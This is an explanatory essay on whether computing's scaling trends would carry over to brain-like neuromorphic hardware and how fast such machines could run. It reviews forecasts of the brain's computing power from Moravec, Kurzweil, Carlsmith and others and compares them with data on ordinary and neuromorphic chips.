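# Whether computing's scaling trends would hold for brain-like machines, and how fast such machines could run

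## The question and the terms it needs

For most of the history of computing, the performance that a fixed sum of money could buy grew roughly exponentially. Many people have used this trend to predict when human-level artificial intelligence will arrive. They estimate how much computation a human brain performs, then extrapolate the growth in computer performance to find the year when an affordable machine will reach that estimate. This method assumes that ordinary computers are the right kind of machine. It may fail if intelligence needs hardware organised like a brain, with memory and processing mixed together in a great many small units that exchange signals.

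The roboticist Hans Moravec made a well-known forecast of this kind in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He began with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs already did a similar job. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, which comes to a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS, and he expected cheap machines of that power in the 2020s. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reasoned similarly in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He compared estimates of the brain's processing power with the growth of hardware, and made a case for expecting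 superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century.

The date this kind of argument predicts depends far more on the growth rate than on the estimate of the brain's computing power. According to Moravec's *Power and Presence* (1998), personal computers in 1997 provided a little over 100 MIPS, and computer power was doubling every year. By his estimate, matching the brain required a million times more power, or about twenty doublings. That would take twenty years at one doubling a year, but eighty years at one every four years. If his estimate for the brain was too low by a factor of a thousand, computers would need about ten more doublings, which would add only ten years at one doubling a year. If the machine that intelligence needs doesn't improve regularly at all, the argument can't be used to predict a date.

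Whether intelligence needs brain-like hardware is unsettled. Kurzweil, in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, granted that the organisation of computing resources matters at least as much as their quantity. Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science*, suspected that standard sequential computers would be enough, much as aeroplanes fly without copying birds. The language models behind recent progress run on ordinary chips, which is some evidence for Wolfram's view. Still, it is worth supposing that brain-like hardware is needed, because that raises two separate doubts about the forecast.

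Brain-like machines may not improve as ordinary chips have, because those gains came chiefly from shrinking transistors, and a different kind of machine may depend on other things. It is also unclear how fast such machines could run. Yousefzadeh (2025) points out in *From RISC-V Cores to Neuromorphic Arrays* that the ions that carry signals in the brain move a million times slower than electrons. An electronic brain would not necessarily think a million times faster than a person, because signals take time to travel through a large machine, its parts may have to wait for one another, and a machine that deals with people and physical objects has to wait for them too.

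Either of these doubts could be right without the other. A brain-like machine could get cheaper every year but still run at the pace of a person. Progress would then bring more machines or larger ones, but none that think faster. Or a machine could run a thousand times faster than a person from its first day but never get cheaper.

### Hardware trends and neural scaling laws

A hardware trend is a regular growth over time in some measure of computers. Three of them have names:

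- Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. (Gordon Moore's original projection of 1965 had a doubling every year; Moore slowed it in 1975, as the Computer History Museum's *1965* recounts.)
- Dennard scaling, after a 1974 paper by Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM, is the rule that a smaller transistor uses proportionally less power, so that the heat from each unit of chip area stays constant as more transistors fit into it.
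- Koomey's law is the observation that the number of computations a machine can do with a given amount of energy doubles about every 1.6 years, the figure that Koomey, in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, gives for the period since the first computers.

All three have since slowed or broken down. They also depend on each other. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) explains that without Dennard scaling, a chip with ever more transistors would eventually melt.

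Moravec's forecast used a fourth measure, the MIPS that $1,000 would buy. That number rises when transistors shrink, but also when competition drives down prices. So whether a new architecture would inherit "the trend" depends on which measure is meant. For example, a brain-like chip might gain transistors with each generation without performing more operations per joule.

A neural scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a trained network's error to the network's size, the amount of data, or the computation used in training. *SpikingBrain* (2025), which presents a family of brain-inspired language models, traces the law behind recent large language models to work by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020. Unlike a hardware trend, the curve does not include time, so it would still hold if chips stopped improving tomorrow. Chips could also improve for decades while some new kind of network gained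 little from greater size. A forecast therefore needs the hardware trend to estimate how much computation a budget will buy in a given year, and the scaling law to estimate what a network can do with that computation.

### Neurons, spikes and the place of memory

A neuron is a nerve cell. It usually takes in signals through branches called dendrites and sends them out along a fibre called an axon (Schuman, Potok and colleagues, *A Survey of Neuromorphic Computing and Neural Networks in Hardware*, 2017). The junction between one neuron's axon and another's dendrite is a synapse. Synapses differ in strength, so the same signal may affect one receiving neuron strongly and another hardly at all. Incoming signals shift the voltage across the cell's membrane, and when the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, sending out a spike, a pulse of about 100 millivolts that lasts one or two milliseconds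 (Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues, *Neuronal Dynamics*).

A spiking neural network copies this in simplified form. Its units send brief pulses at particular moments, whereas the units of most artificial networks pass on a continuous value at every step. A popular choice of unit is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which follows one equation:

τ · dv/dt = −(v − V) + R · I

Here v is the membrane voltage, I is the incoming current and R is a resistance. The voltage leaks back towards a resting level V at a rate set by the time constant τ. When v crosses the threshold, the unit emits a spike and v drops back to V.

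Szczerek and Podobas (2025), in *A Quarter of a Century of Neuromorphic Architectures on FPGAs*, estimate that advancing this equation by one millisecond takes about ten arithmetic operations. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the flow of ions through the membrane, takes about 1,200. Any estimate of the brain's work therefore depends on how much of the neuron one thinks a machine has to copy. Moravec's total comes to 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, a tenth of what the leaky unit needs even without counting its synapses. Moravec said that his estimate was for efficient programs that do the job of whole assemblies of a thousand neurons. Anyone who believes that a machine must copy neurons one by one needs a larger number and perhaps a different machine.

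Brain-like machines differ from ordinary computers largely in where they keep memory. An ordinary computer follows the von Neumann design, which separates memory from the processor, so every number has to travel between them before the processor can use it. Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*, put the distance at millimetres to centimetres. In the brain, a synapse both stores the strength of a connection and applies it to the passing signal, so charge has to move only a few hundred nanometres, as Yousefzadeh, Sohail and Varbanescu (2026) note in *Memory Wall is not gone*. Moving data farther takes more time and energy. Yousefzadeh and colleagues write that in modern AI chips, fetching a single eight-bit weight (the stored strength of one connection) from memory outside the processor core often takes more than ten times the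 energy of the arithmetic that uses it.

Neuromorphic chips address this problem by dividing the memory into many small pieces and placing a small processor beside each. Carver Mead coined "neuromorphic" for circuits with analogue components that mimic nervous tissue. Engineers now use the term much more broadly and still don't agree on what it covers. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) treats placing memory and processing together as the defining property. Szczerek and Podobas consider computing with neurons and synapses and communicating by spikes essential, and treat the position of the memory as a design decision. The position of the memory matters more for forecasting, because it determines which parts of a chip have to improve.

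On a digital neuromorphic chip, each core typically stores the weights and current states of many neurons. When one of those neurons fires, the core sends a small packet over wires that all the cores share. Yousefzadeh explains that the packet must include a label for its source, because a pulse alone on shared wires would not identify where it came from. The receiving cores look up the relevant connections and update their own neurons, while cores that receive nothing stay idle. Engineers call this event-driven operation, meaning that a unit acts when a signal reaches it, without waiting for a shared clock or time step.

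### Three things people call a new architecture

Someone who thinks that AI needs a new architecture may mean a new algorithm, a new arrangement of ordinary transistors, or new physical devices. The doubt about whether computing's scaling trends would hold applies differently to each.

A new algorithm can run on existing chips. *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) presents a network that works through local interactions between neurons and synapses, and includes a version for GPUs, the graphics processors on which most AI now runs. *SpikingBrain* uses software to turn a language model's activity into spikes. Networks like these benefit from every improvement in ordinary chips. The remaining doubt is that the algorithm may not suit the hardware. Yousefzadeh calls the training of spiking networks on GPUs extremely slow. But if the mismatch slows the networks by some constant factor, it delays the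 forecast by a fixed number of doublings and doesn't change the growth rate.

Digital neuromorphic chips, such as IBM's TrueNorth and Intel's Loihi, are built from ordinary transistors in a different arrangement. Their designers can move to each new process node (a chip manufacturing generation, labelled in nanometres) and get smaller, faster parts, so these chips should share in much of the trend. But their improvement also depends heavily on how fast memory cells shrink, which may not match the pace for processors. A fast processor can handle hundreds of slow neurons by taking them in turn, but every neuron's weights and state have to stay in memory the whole time. Yousefzadeh and colleagues report that memory fills more than 80% of the area of recent chips and draws most of the power.

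Analogue hardware uses the physics of a circuit to compute, instead of calculating with numbers step by step. It lets a voltage build up on a capacitor, for example, much as it does on a neuron's membrane. New materials allow the memory itself to compute this way, which engineers call in-memory computing. Each cell in a grid stores a weight as an electrical conductance. The input arrives as a voltage, and the current through the cell is the product of the two. Currents that meet on a shared wire add up, so the grid does a multiplication and a sum for every column without moving the stored weights.

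The doubt about growth is strongest for analogue circuits and for memory cells made from new materials. Analogue designers have to redesign their circuits completely for each process node, according to Yousefzadeh, and smaller analogue parts are more vulnerable to noise. In *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Approaches for the Design of Neuromorphic Processing Systems*, Frenkel, Bol and Indiveri (2021) rate the potential to gain from shrinking as high for digital designs, medium for mixed ones and low for analogue ones. Memory cells made from new materials have further problems, including conductances that vary and materials that are hard to fit into standard chip-making, according to Katti and colleagues. Rapid progress is still possible because a new device could start its own growth trend, but we can't tell from the transistor's history how steep that trend would be.

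### Measuring speed against a brain

Some neuromorphic chips run at the brain's pace by design, so matching that pace is not by itself evidence that a chip could not run faster. Frenkel and colleagues give the arithmetic for one style of analogue circuit, in which a current of one nanoampere takes a millisecond to charge a one-picofarad capacitor through one volt. That is close to the timing of real neurons and suits a chip that has to process sounds and images as they arrive. A larger current charges the same capacitor sooner, which makes the circuit run faster than biological neurons.

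Researchers who simulate nervous tissue express speed as a real-time factor. Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive community race*, define it as the time on the clock divided by the biological time that the simulation covers:

real-time factor = T(clock) / T(biological)

If a machine takes 2 seconds to simulate 20 seconds of brain activity, its factor is 0.1 and it runs ten times faster than the brain. If it takes 60 seconds, its factor is 3. A smaller factor means a faster machine, and a factor of 1 matches the brain's speed. The factor differs from "speedup" in parallel computing, which compares the time a job takes on many processors with the time it takes on one, so a program can have a hundredfold speedup and still run far slower than the brain.

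An average can also hide delays. *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019) distinguishes a machine that keeps to real time at every step from one that only finishes the whole run on schedule. The difference matters a lot for a robot that has to catch a ball, but hardly at all for a recorded experiment.

The matching unit of work is the synaptic event, the delivery of one spike through one connection. Spikes would be a poor unit because a single spike goes through thousands of connections, about 3,900 on average in the model of a small patch of cortex that Senk and colleagues use as a benchmark. Dividing the energy a machine consumes by the number of synaptic events gives the energy per event, which can be compared across very different machines.

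The real-time factor needs a biological timescale for comparison. A simulated neuron has one, because the real neuron's timing is known in milliseconds. A new algorithm based only loosely on the brain may have no such timescale, and then the only fair comparison is between how long the machine and a person take to do the same task.

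## What forecasters and neuroscientists have argued

Moravec and Kurzweil, the best-known forecasters to extrapolate from hardware, both reasoned in five steps:

1. Estimate how many operations a second a computer would need to do the brain's work.
2. Choose a price at which people would buy such a computer.
3. Plot how many operations a second that sum has bought in past years.
4. Extend the curve until it reaches the estimate.
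5. Argue that the software will be ready by then.

Step 4 is the one that assumes an unchanged architecture, because the curve records only the prices of machines that people have already built.

### How Moravec and Kurzweil filled in the steps

Moravec based his figure of 100 million MIPS on the retina, then looked for other evidence to support it. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, was equivalent, for chess, to a 3-million-MIPS machine, about a thirtieth of his figure for a whole brain. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would make the two players roughly equal. This is weak support, since nobody had measured that efficiency. Moravec also compared the brain's memory with its speed. If each of its 100 trillion synapses holds about a byte, the brain stores 100 million megabytes, or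 one megabyte for each MIPS, which is about the ratio computers had kept throughout their history.

Moravec set the price at $1,000 because he expected human-like machines to make economic sense only once they cost less than humans. He considered architecture only as a matter of cost. A universal computer, he wrote, may use ten or more times the resources of a machine specialised for one task, but its owner can reprogram it when the task changes. On that view, a brain-like machine might start with a tenfold advantage, and ordinary computers, doubling every year, would close that gap in a little over three years.

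Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, counted connections instead. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second in each connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much by about 2023. (He also held that electronic circuits were ten million times faster than neurons, which is a claim about speed and not price.)

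From the year 2000 onwards, Kurzweil's curve includes only the simple calculations that a neural network makes at each connection. He took these to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary calculations, particularly on analogue circuits under digital control, and equated the saving with about six years of progress. He therefore allowed for a change of architecture, but treated it as a one-time drop in price, after which prices would keep falling as before. This drop helps explain why he and Moravec predicted the same decade even though his estimate of the brain's computing power was 200 times as large.

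Kurzweil defended this assumption by plotting 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. He found that speed per dollar had kept growing through five technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. Progress in each technology slowed as it neared its limits, and then another technology replaced it. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to replace flat chips.

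Kurzweil's graph is good evidence that growth can continue through a change of technology, but much weaker evidence about any particular successor. He plotted famous machines, and a technology tends to produce famous machines once it has started to succeed, so the graph leaves out designs that never got cheaper. The machines on it also all did arithmetic, so each new one could take over the work of the last. A brain-like machine that does something else wouldn't obviously continue the trend.

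### Later estimates, and how the dates have fared

Later researchers handled step 1 more carefully. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) estimated the computing power needed to copy a human brain in software at different levels of detail. Their estimates were 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second) for a network of spiking neurons, 10²² for a model that follows the cells' electrical behaviour more closely, and 10²⁵ for one that also includes their metabolism.

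Grace (2015), of the research group AI Impacts, calculated what running a brain would cost under each of these estimates. A dollar an hour then paid for about 10¹³ FLOP/s, so Moravec's estimate implied a cost of about $3 an hour, and the three from Sandberg and Bostrom implied $100,000, $1 billion and $1 trillion an hour. Grace estimated that prices were falling tenfold every four years. At that rate, the three higher costs would match the pay of a worker earning $100 an hour by 2027, 2043 and 2055. The cost under Moravec's estimate had already fallen to that level by about 2009. No robot revolution followed, so either Moravec's figure was too low or something other than hardware was missing.

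Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating the answer. The first is to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it does, and Kurzweil's multiplication is a simple version. The second is to scale up from a part of the brain whose job machines can already do, as Moravec did. The third is to set an upper bound using the brain's energy supply and the minimum energy physically required to erase a bit. The fourth is to use the amount of communication inside the brain. Carlsmith found 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible, thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹.

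His range is far below Sandberg and Bostrom's higher figures mainly because he estimated what it takes to do the tasks a brain does, while they estimated what it takes to copy a brain. A machine might well do those tasks without copying the brain's metabolism.

Carlsmith also deliberately left architecture out of his estimate of the FLOP/s needed for a brain. He assumed that the computer has enough memory and communication to keep its processors busy, and warned that real machines may not. Eugene Izhikevich's brain simulation, for example, would have needed 10,000 terabytes of memory to store its synaptic weights. He didn't have that much, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

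The older dates can be checked against Carlsmith's prices. In 2020 a V100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, provided about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for about $10,000. The table shows how much computing power the price each forecaster had in mind would buy at that rate.

| Forecast | FLOP/s for one brain | Price of machine | Year forecast | FLOP/s for that price in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 × 10¹³ (Grace's conversion) | $1,000 | 2020s | 10¹³ |
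| Kurzweil | 2 × 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | 2023 | 10¹³ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking network | 10¹⁸ | $1 million | 2019 or 2042 | 10¹⁶ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical detail | 10²² | $1 million | 2033 or 2068 | 10¹⁶ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, metabolism | 10²⁵ | $1 million | 2044 or 2087 | 10¹⁶ |

Sandberg and Bostrom gave two dates for each level, an earlier one extrapolated from supercomputer prices and a later one from retail prices. Their 2019 date was too early, since a million dollars then bought only a hundredth of the computing power they required. Meeting Kurzweil's date would have required a 2,000-fold improvement in three years. Moravec's forecast has been the most accurate, since $1,000 bought about a third of the computing power he thought necessary at the start of his decade.

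In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recounts how he revised his forecast over decades. In 1974 he put the brain at 10¹² operations a second and thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build the machine in ten years. By the mid-1980s he expected 10¹³ operations a second in a $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030. By 2004 he expected 10¹⁴ in a $1,000 computer by about 2030. This target required a hundred times more computing per dollar than the one from the 1980s, but the date had hardly moved because prices had fallen faster than he expected. Prices may not keep falling that fast. Grace quotes Moravec as saying in 2009 that cost reductions had slowed since 1990 and that closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years.

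### What the estimates may leave out

The machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers objected in 2015 that Kurzweil had relied on outdated neuroscience. In his multiplication, Kurzweil treated a neuron as simply adding up its inputs and firing. But dendrites also produce spikes, which can amplify signals in neighbouring branches before anything reaches the cell body. Dettmers compared a single neuron to a small two-layer image-recognition network. He added that neurons can learn through their proteins even when they don't fire, and that they change which genes they use as they work. He thought these discoveries raised estimates of the brain's computing power by many orders of magnitude. He also thought Kurzweil's forecast of hardware growth was out of date, and concluded that runaway technological change was unlikely this century.

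Many neuroscientists also think that engineers have left a lot out. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of neuroscientists and engineers, lists processes that deserve more attention, including computation in dendrites, changing states inside synapses, and activity in the brain's non-neuronal glial cells.

This objection hurts Kurzweil's estimate more than Moravec's. The neurons of the retina also have dendrites, proteins and genes, but a fairly short program can detect edges without imitating any of them. Moravec only needed the program to do the same job as the retina. But Carlsmith gives Moravec's method less weight, partly because the retina may differ from the rest of the brain, and some recent models of retinal neurons point to higher numbers.

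If Dettmers is right and the true figure is a million times higher than Kurzweil's, the forecast would be delayed by 24 years at Grace's rate of a factor of ten every four years. The objection would be much more serious if the extra mechanisms required a new kind of hardware that doesn't follow the trend.

Expert opinion can't settle how much of the brain's complexity a machine needs. Carlsmith noticed that some of the experts he consulted started with a simple model that had worked reasonably well and wanted evidence that anything more was necessary, while others started with the full complexity of the cell and wanted evidence that it was safe to simplify. Neuroscientists can establish that a mechanism exists, but they mostly don't know what task a given circuit performs, so they can't say which mechanisms the task requires.

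Attempts to understand simpler systems have also had limited success. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of its connections since 1986, but as of Carlsmith's report, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Carlsmith also describes a 2017 experiment in which Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor. Although they could observe everything in the chip, they found interesting patterns but no useful account of how it processes information. Carlsmith adds that the experts he consulted weren't a representative sample, and that the way he found them may have favoured people with lower estimates.

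### Whether such estimates can date AI at all

Yudkowsky (2021) argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that even a correct estimate of the brain's computation would tell us very little about when human-level AI will arrive. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when computers can run on 20 watts. In his view, a brain and a machine can reach the same result in such different ways that there is no reason to expect them to use the same amount of any resource. For instance, a computer might replace many of the brain's parallel operations with fewer sequential ones.

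His essay is written as imaginary conversations with past forecasters, starting with Moravec, who projected in 1988 that strong AI would arrive in about 2010. Its main target was a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Unlike Moravec, Cotra counted the computation needed to train a system as well as to run it. One image classifier that Carlsmith mentions took about 10¹⁹ operations to train but only about 10¹⁰ to classify a picture. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Cotra gave a 10% chance of "transformative AI" by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

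Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra with predicting the current AI boom and finds that most of her disputed assumptions held up. But it judges that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible, and reports that most current estimates run from the late 2020s to the 2040s. So a forecaster can be right about the importance of computation and still get the date wrong by decades. Moravec's 2010 was too early and Cotra's 2052 now looks too late, which is roughly what one would expect if Yudkowsky is right that the method does little to constrain the date.

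Estimates of the brain's computing power still have a more modest use. Grace points out that if society has passed the hardware level of a brain without getting human-level AI, hardware can't be all that matters. Yudkowsky's objection to predicting AI in the 2020s from counts of the brain's operations also applies to arguments for a late date. If he is right, slow progress in neuromorphic chips can't show that AI will come in the 2080s, unless there's a separate argument that AI needs those chips.

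### A new exponential, or no break in the old one

There are two optimistic replies to the worry that a brain-like architecture would fall off the hardware trend. One is that it could start a trend of its own. Aimone (2017), in *Exponential scaling of neural algorithms*, asked whether brain-inspired computing would bring a one-off gain in efficiency or lasting exponential growth, and argued that lasting growth was possible. He described a feedback loop:

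1. Smaller electronics make better sensors, which let neuroscientists record from more neurons at once.
2. The recordings improve their understanding of the brain.
3. That understanding suggests new algorithms and new designs for computers.
4. The better computers help neuroscientists to collect and analyse still more data.

There is some evidence for the early part of the loop. Aimone notes that the number of neurons recorded in a single experiment had grown exponentially for decades. The link between step 2 and step 3 is weaker. By his own account, deep learning drew on neuroscience from the 1950s and 1960s, and its networks were not fundamentally different from those of the 1980s and 1990s. It took off because of large data sets and fast GPUs, and the recent growth in neural recordings had little to do with it.

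Aimone expected the next advances to come from networks that handle time through internal feedback, as the brain's circuits do. The field instead turned to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which dropped that feedback and suited existing chips. Doug Burger and Nicolò Fusi of Microsoft Research discussed the reasons with Subutai Ahmad of Numenta, a company that studies the brain, in *Will machines ever be intelligent?* (2026). Burger recalled that the older networks had to work through a sequence step by step, while the transformer could do much more in parallel. Fusi thought the older designs were good enough to learn the same data, and that the transformer won because it let information flow freely and computed efficiently.

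Aimone's proposal also has no agreed unit of progress. He considered measuring how much training data an algorithm needs, but doubted that this would suit future algorithms. He wasn't satisfied with counting synaptic operations either, because nobody knows how they relate to intelligence. Without a number to plot, as Moore's law had, we can't tell whether brain-inspired computing is growing exponentially, let alone extrapolate its growth. Funding may also be a problem. Fellous and colleagues list the main AI companies' preference for investing in current methods among the field's weaknesses.

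The other reply is that hardware trends need not break. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, has argued that a brain-like algorithm could run on ordinary chips. Carlsmith's estimates fit this view, since they require only that enough ordinary arithmetic could do the brain's tasks, even on a computer with a different architecture. I don't see an obstacle to this in the objections above. A programmer could still write code for extra dendritic computation, for example. The remaining problem is the overhead of moving data between memory and processor, which could be large for an algorithm that constantly reads and changes trillions of connections.

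### Does intelligence need a new architecture?

The success of ordinary chips is the best evidence that intelligence doesn't need brain-like hardware. By late 2026, language models running on them had solved famous open problems in mathematics and could often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day. Anyone who thinks brain-like hardware is necessary has to explain which abilities are still missing and why different hardware would supply them.

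Fellous and colleagues point out that language models do as well as people or better on many language tasks, but can still be thrown off by small changes to a problem that wouldn't trouble a person. The models learn during a long and expensive training phase and then stop, and attempts to make them learn continually tend to damage what they already know. The workshop's participants also hypothesised that a generally intelligent agent needs a body, because the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent have one. But the fact that evolution produced intelligence in animals with bodies doesn't show that a body is necessary. Even if it is, a robot can run on ordinary chips.

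Ahmad makes a more detailed case, based on the human neocortex. This large outer layer of the brain consists of roughly 100,000 similar units called cortical columns. On Numenta's theory, each column builds its own model of the world, and the columns work in parallel and vote on what they perceive. They also never stop learning. Ahmad cites a study of adult mice in which about 30% of the synapses in one part of the brain disappeared every four days and new ones replaced them. He doesn't think that transformers are intelligent in the way a three-year-old is. Fusi defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a variety of environments. By that standard he considers current models intelligent but uneven, since they can prove difficult theorems and still fail at quite simple tasks. He and Ahmad disagree partly about what "intelligence" means.

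Earlier in the discussion, Burger asked whether 100,000 small transformers, wired together like cortical columns, could do the same job. Ahmad replied that they would lack three features of the columns. Cortical columns start movements of their own, so they can't learn from a fixed recording. They also learn continuously, and each neuron learns from its own predictions, without an error signal from the top of the network. All three features concern how the brain learns, and a programmer could try to reproduce each on a GPU. Ahmad said only that the change might "potentially" extend to hardware. His argument therefore supports a new algorithm much better than it supports a new kind of chip.

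Ahmad argues for new hardware on grounds of efficiency. The neocortex has about 70 trillion synapses and runs on about 12 watts, while he estimates that a model with 70 trillion parameters would need about a megawatt on today's best GPUs. Fusi was wary of such comparisons because the two systems do very different things. A transformer can repeat a password after reading the whole of the *Odyssey*, which most people can't. But even if we accept Ahmad's figure, a megawatt costs about $100 an hour at ten cents a kilowatt-hour, which equals the wage of Grace's expensive worker before counting the cost of the chips. Running such a system on ordinary hardware would therefore be very expensive, but possible.

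Much of the brain's efficiency may come from most of it being idle at any moment. Ahmad and Burger estimate that about 1% of neurons are active at any moment and that about 1% of the possible connections exist, so the brain uses only about one in 10,000 of the possible paths. Fellous and colleagues note that GPUs are good at dense arithmetic, in which every number counts, but poor at skipping numbers that don't. If a GPU had to do all the work that the brain skips, it would do up to 10,000 times as much work as necessary. At the rate of progress Grace measured in 2015, ordinary chips would take 16 years to make up that difference, and longer if progress has slowed.

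## The historical record of ordinary and brain-like chips

Ordinary chips have kept improving since Moravec and Kurzweil drew their curves. Recent gains have come less from smaller transistors than from designing chips around one kind of arithmetic and from companies buying far more of them. Digital brain-like chips can also use smaller transistors, but they have much less to gain from circuits designed for a different kind of network or from spending on other chips.

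### Where the growth of ordinary chips came from

The number of transistors on a chip has grown the most steadily. Katti and colleagues trace it from a few thousand per processor in the 1970s to more than 10 billion in 2020. Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, rose from a few megahertz to 3 or 4 gigahertz by the early 2000s and has barely changed since. Processors kept getting faster at running a single stream of instructions until about 2010, when they were nearly a thousand times faster at it than in the late 1980s. That speed then levelled off too. Designers have since used the extra transistors to put more processors side by side, which only helps with work that programmers can divide.

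The energy needed for one operation fell from about 100 joules in the 1940s to around a picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) in recent AI chips. Katti and colleagues give 100 femtojoules (a tenth of a picojoule) as the usual estimate of the lowest that today's transistor technology can reach, which would leave room for about three more doublings of efficiency. But the limit depends on what counts as an operation, since arithmetic on shorter numbers takes less energy. Dally's *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024) describes a tiny test chip that uses about 10 femtojoules per operation on four-bit numbers, or 95.6 trillion operations per joule.

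Dally, the chief scientist of the chip designer Nvidia, also breaks down the growth of his company's chips by cause. Between 2012 and 2024, the speed at which a single Nvidia chip could run a trained network grew about 5,000-fold. He attributes this to five things:

- Shorter numbers, from 32 bits down to 4, made chips 16 to 32 times faster.
- Complex instructions added a factor of about 12.5. Fetching an instruction and its inputs costs about 30 picojoules, while one simple multiplication and addition costs 1.5, so a chip that works through them one at a time spends nearly all its energy on overhead. An instruction that multiplies whole blocks of numbers cuts the overhead to less than a fifth of the useful work.
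- Newer manufacturing processes, from 28 nanometres to 4, added a factor of 2.5 to 3.
- Sparsity, which means skipping some of the multiplications by zero, added a factor of 2.
- Larger chips added another factor of 2.

The upper figures multiply to 4,800, close to the total. Manufacturing's share is only 8 to 10% a year. That figure probably understates what smaller transistors contributed, because the extra arithmetic units behind the other gains had to fit on the chip. Even so, a chip that had gained from manufacturing alone would now be hundreds of times slower than Nvidia's.

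More recent figures come from *What you need to know about AI chips*, which the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026. Performance per chip has grown about 60% a year since 2015, but only 36% a year if the number format is held at 16 bits. Shorter formats and special circuits for multiplying matrices account for the difference. Epoch AI thinks the easy gains from shorter numbers were mostly gone by 2025, since a 4-bit format has little room left to shrink. Nvidia therefore can't repeat its gain from shorter numbers, the largest factor on Dally's list.

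The measure closest to Moravec's is performance per dollar. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts its growth at 49% a year since 2023, or a doubling every 1.7 years. This estimate covers only twelve quarters and depends heavily on one generation of chips. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Since the early 2010s, it has doubled about every 2.5 years.

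Both rates are slower than the tenfold every four years, or doubling every 1.2 years, that Grace measured in 2015. To make up for the 10,000-fold extra work that a GPU might do on idle connections, ordinary chips would need 16 years at Grace's rate, 23 years at the rate since 2023, and 33 years at the longer-run rate.

Improvement in energy efficiency has slowed less. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years for AI chips, compared with 1.6 years under Koomey's law for the whole history of computers.

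Spending has grown much faster than any of these. Epoch AI estimates that buyers spent about $4 billion on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, after adjusting for inflation. Spending rose 16-fold over that period, while performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found a more even split in leading AI supercomputers, whose performance grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025. Performance per chip and the number of chips each grew 1.6-fold a year, and the machines' cost nearly doubled every year. The largest in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion and drew 300 megawatts.

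This growth in spending doesn't help Moravec's forecast, because he fixed the machine's price at $1,000. But it brings forward the year when somebody can first build a machine of a given size, and that year may matter more if the first human-level AI is large and expensive.

### What a digital neuromorphic chip would inherit

Digital neuromorphic chips, unlike analogue ones, can move easily to newer manufacturing processes, but small projects often use older processes. For example, SpiNNaker2, the second version of a neuromorphic machine that began at the University of Manchester, uses a 22-nanometre process, while Nvidia's H100 uses a 5-nanometre one.

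Loihi 2, which Intel released in 2021, is an exception. Intel made it on an early version of its Intel 4 process, before the process was ready for products. Cutress (2021), in *Intel Rolls Out New Loihi 2 Neuromorphic Chip*, explains that such a research chip suits a process that still has problems. The chip is small, so each wafer contains more working copies, and its 128 identical cores help engineers check that the process gives consistent results. It also had no sales deadline to meet. Intel's researchers therefore got early access to a process that a small outside team would have struggled to get.

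Loihi 2 packs 2.3 billion transistors into 31 square millimetres, or about 74 million per square millimetre, well below the 200 million or so that Intel's earlier announcements had suggested for the process. Cutress offers several possible reasons: memory may take up a good part of the area, the team may have cared more about making the chip work than about making it fast, and looser packing makes it easier to refine an unfinished process.

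The shortfall is a factor of 2.7, or about three years of Moore's law. If every later generation fell short by the same factor, a forecast would be delayed by about three years, but its growth rate wouldn't change. We can't tell from one development chip whether that would happen, and some of the causes Cutress gives for the shortfall should disappear once the process matures.

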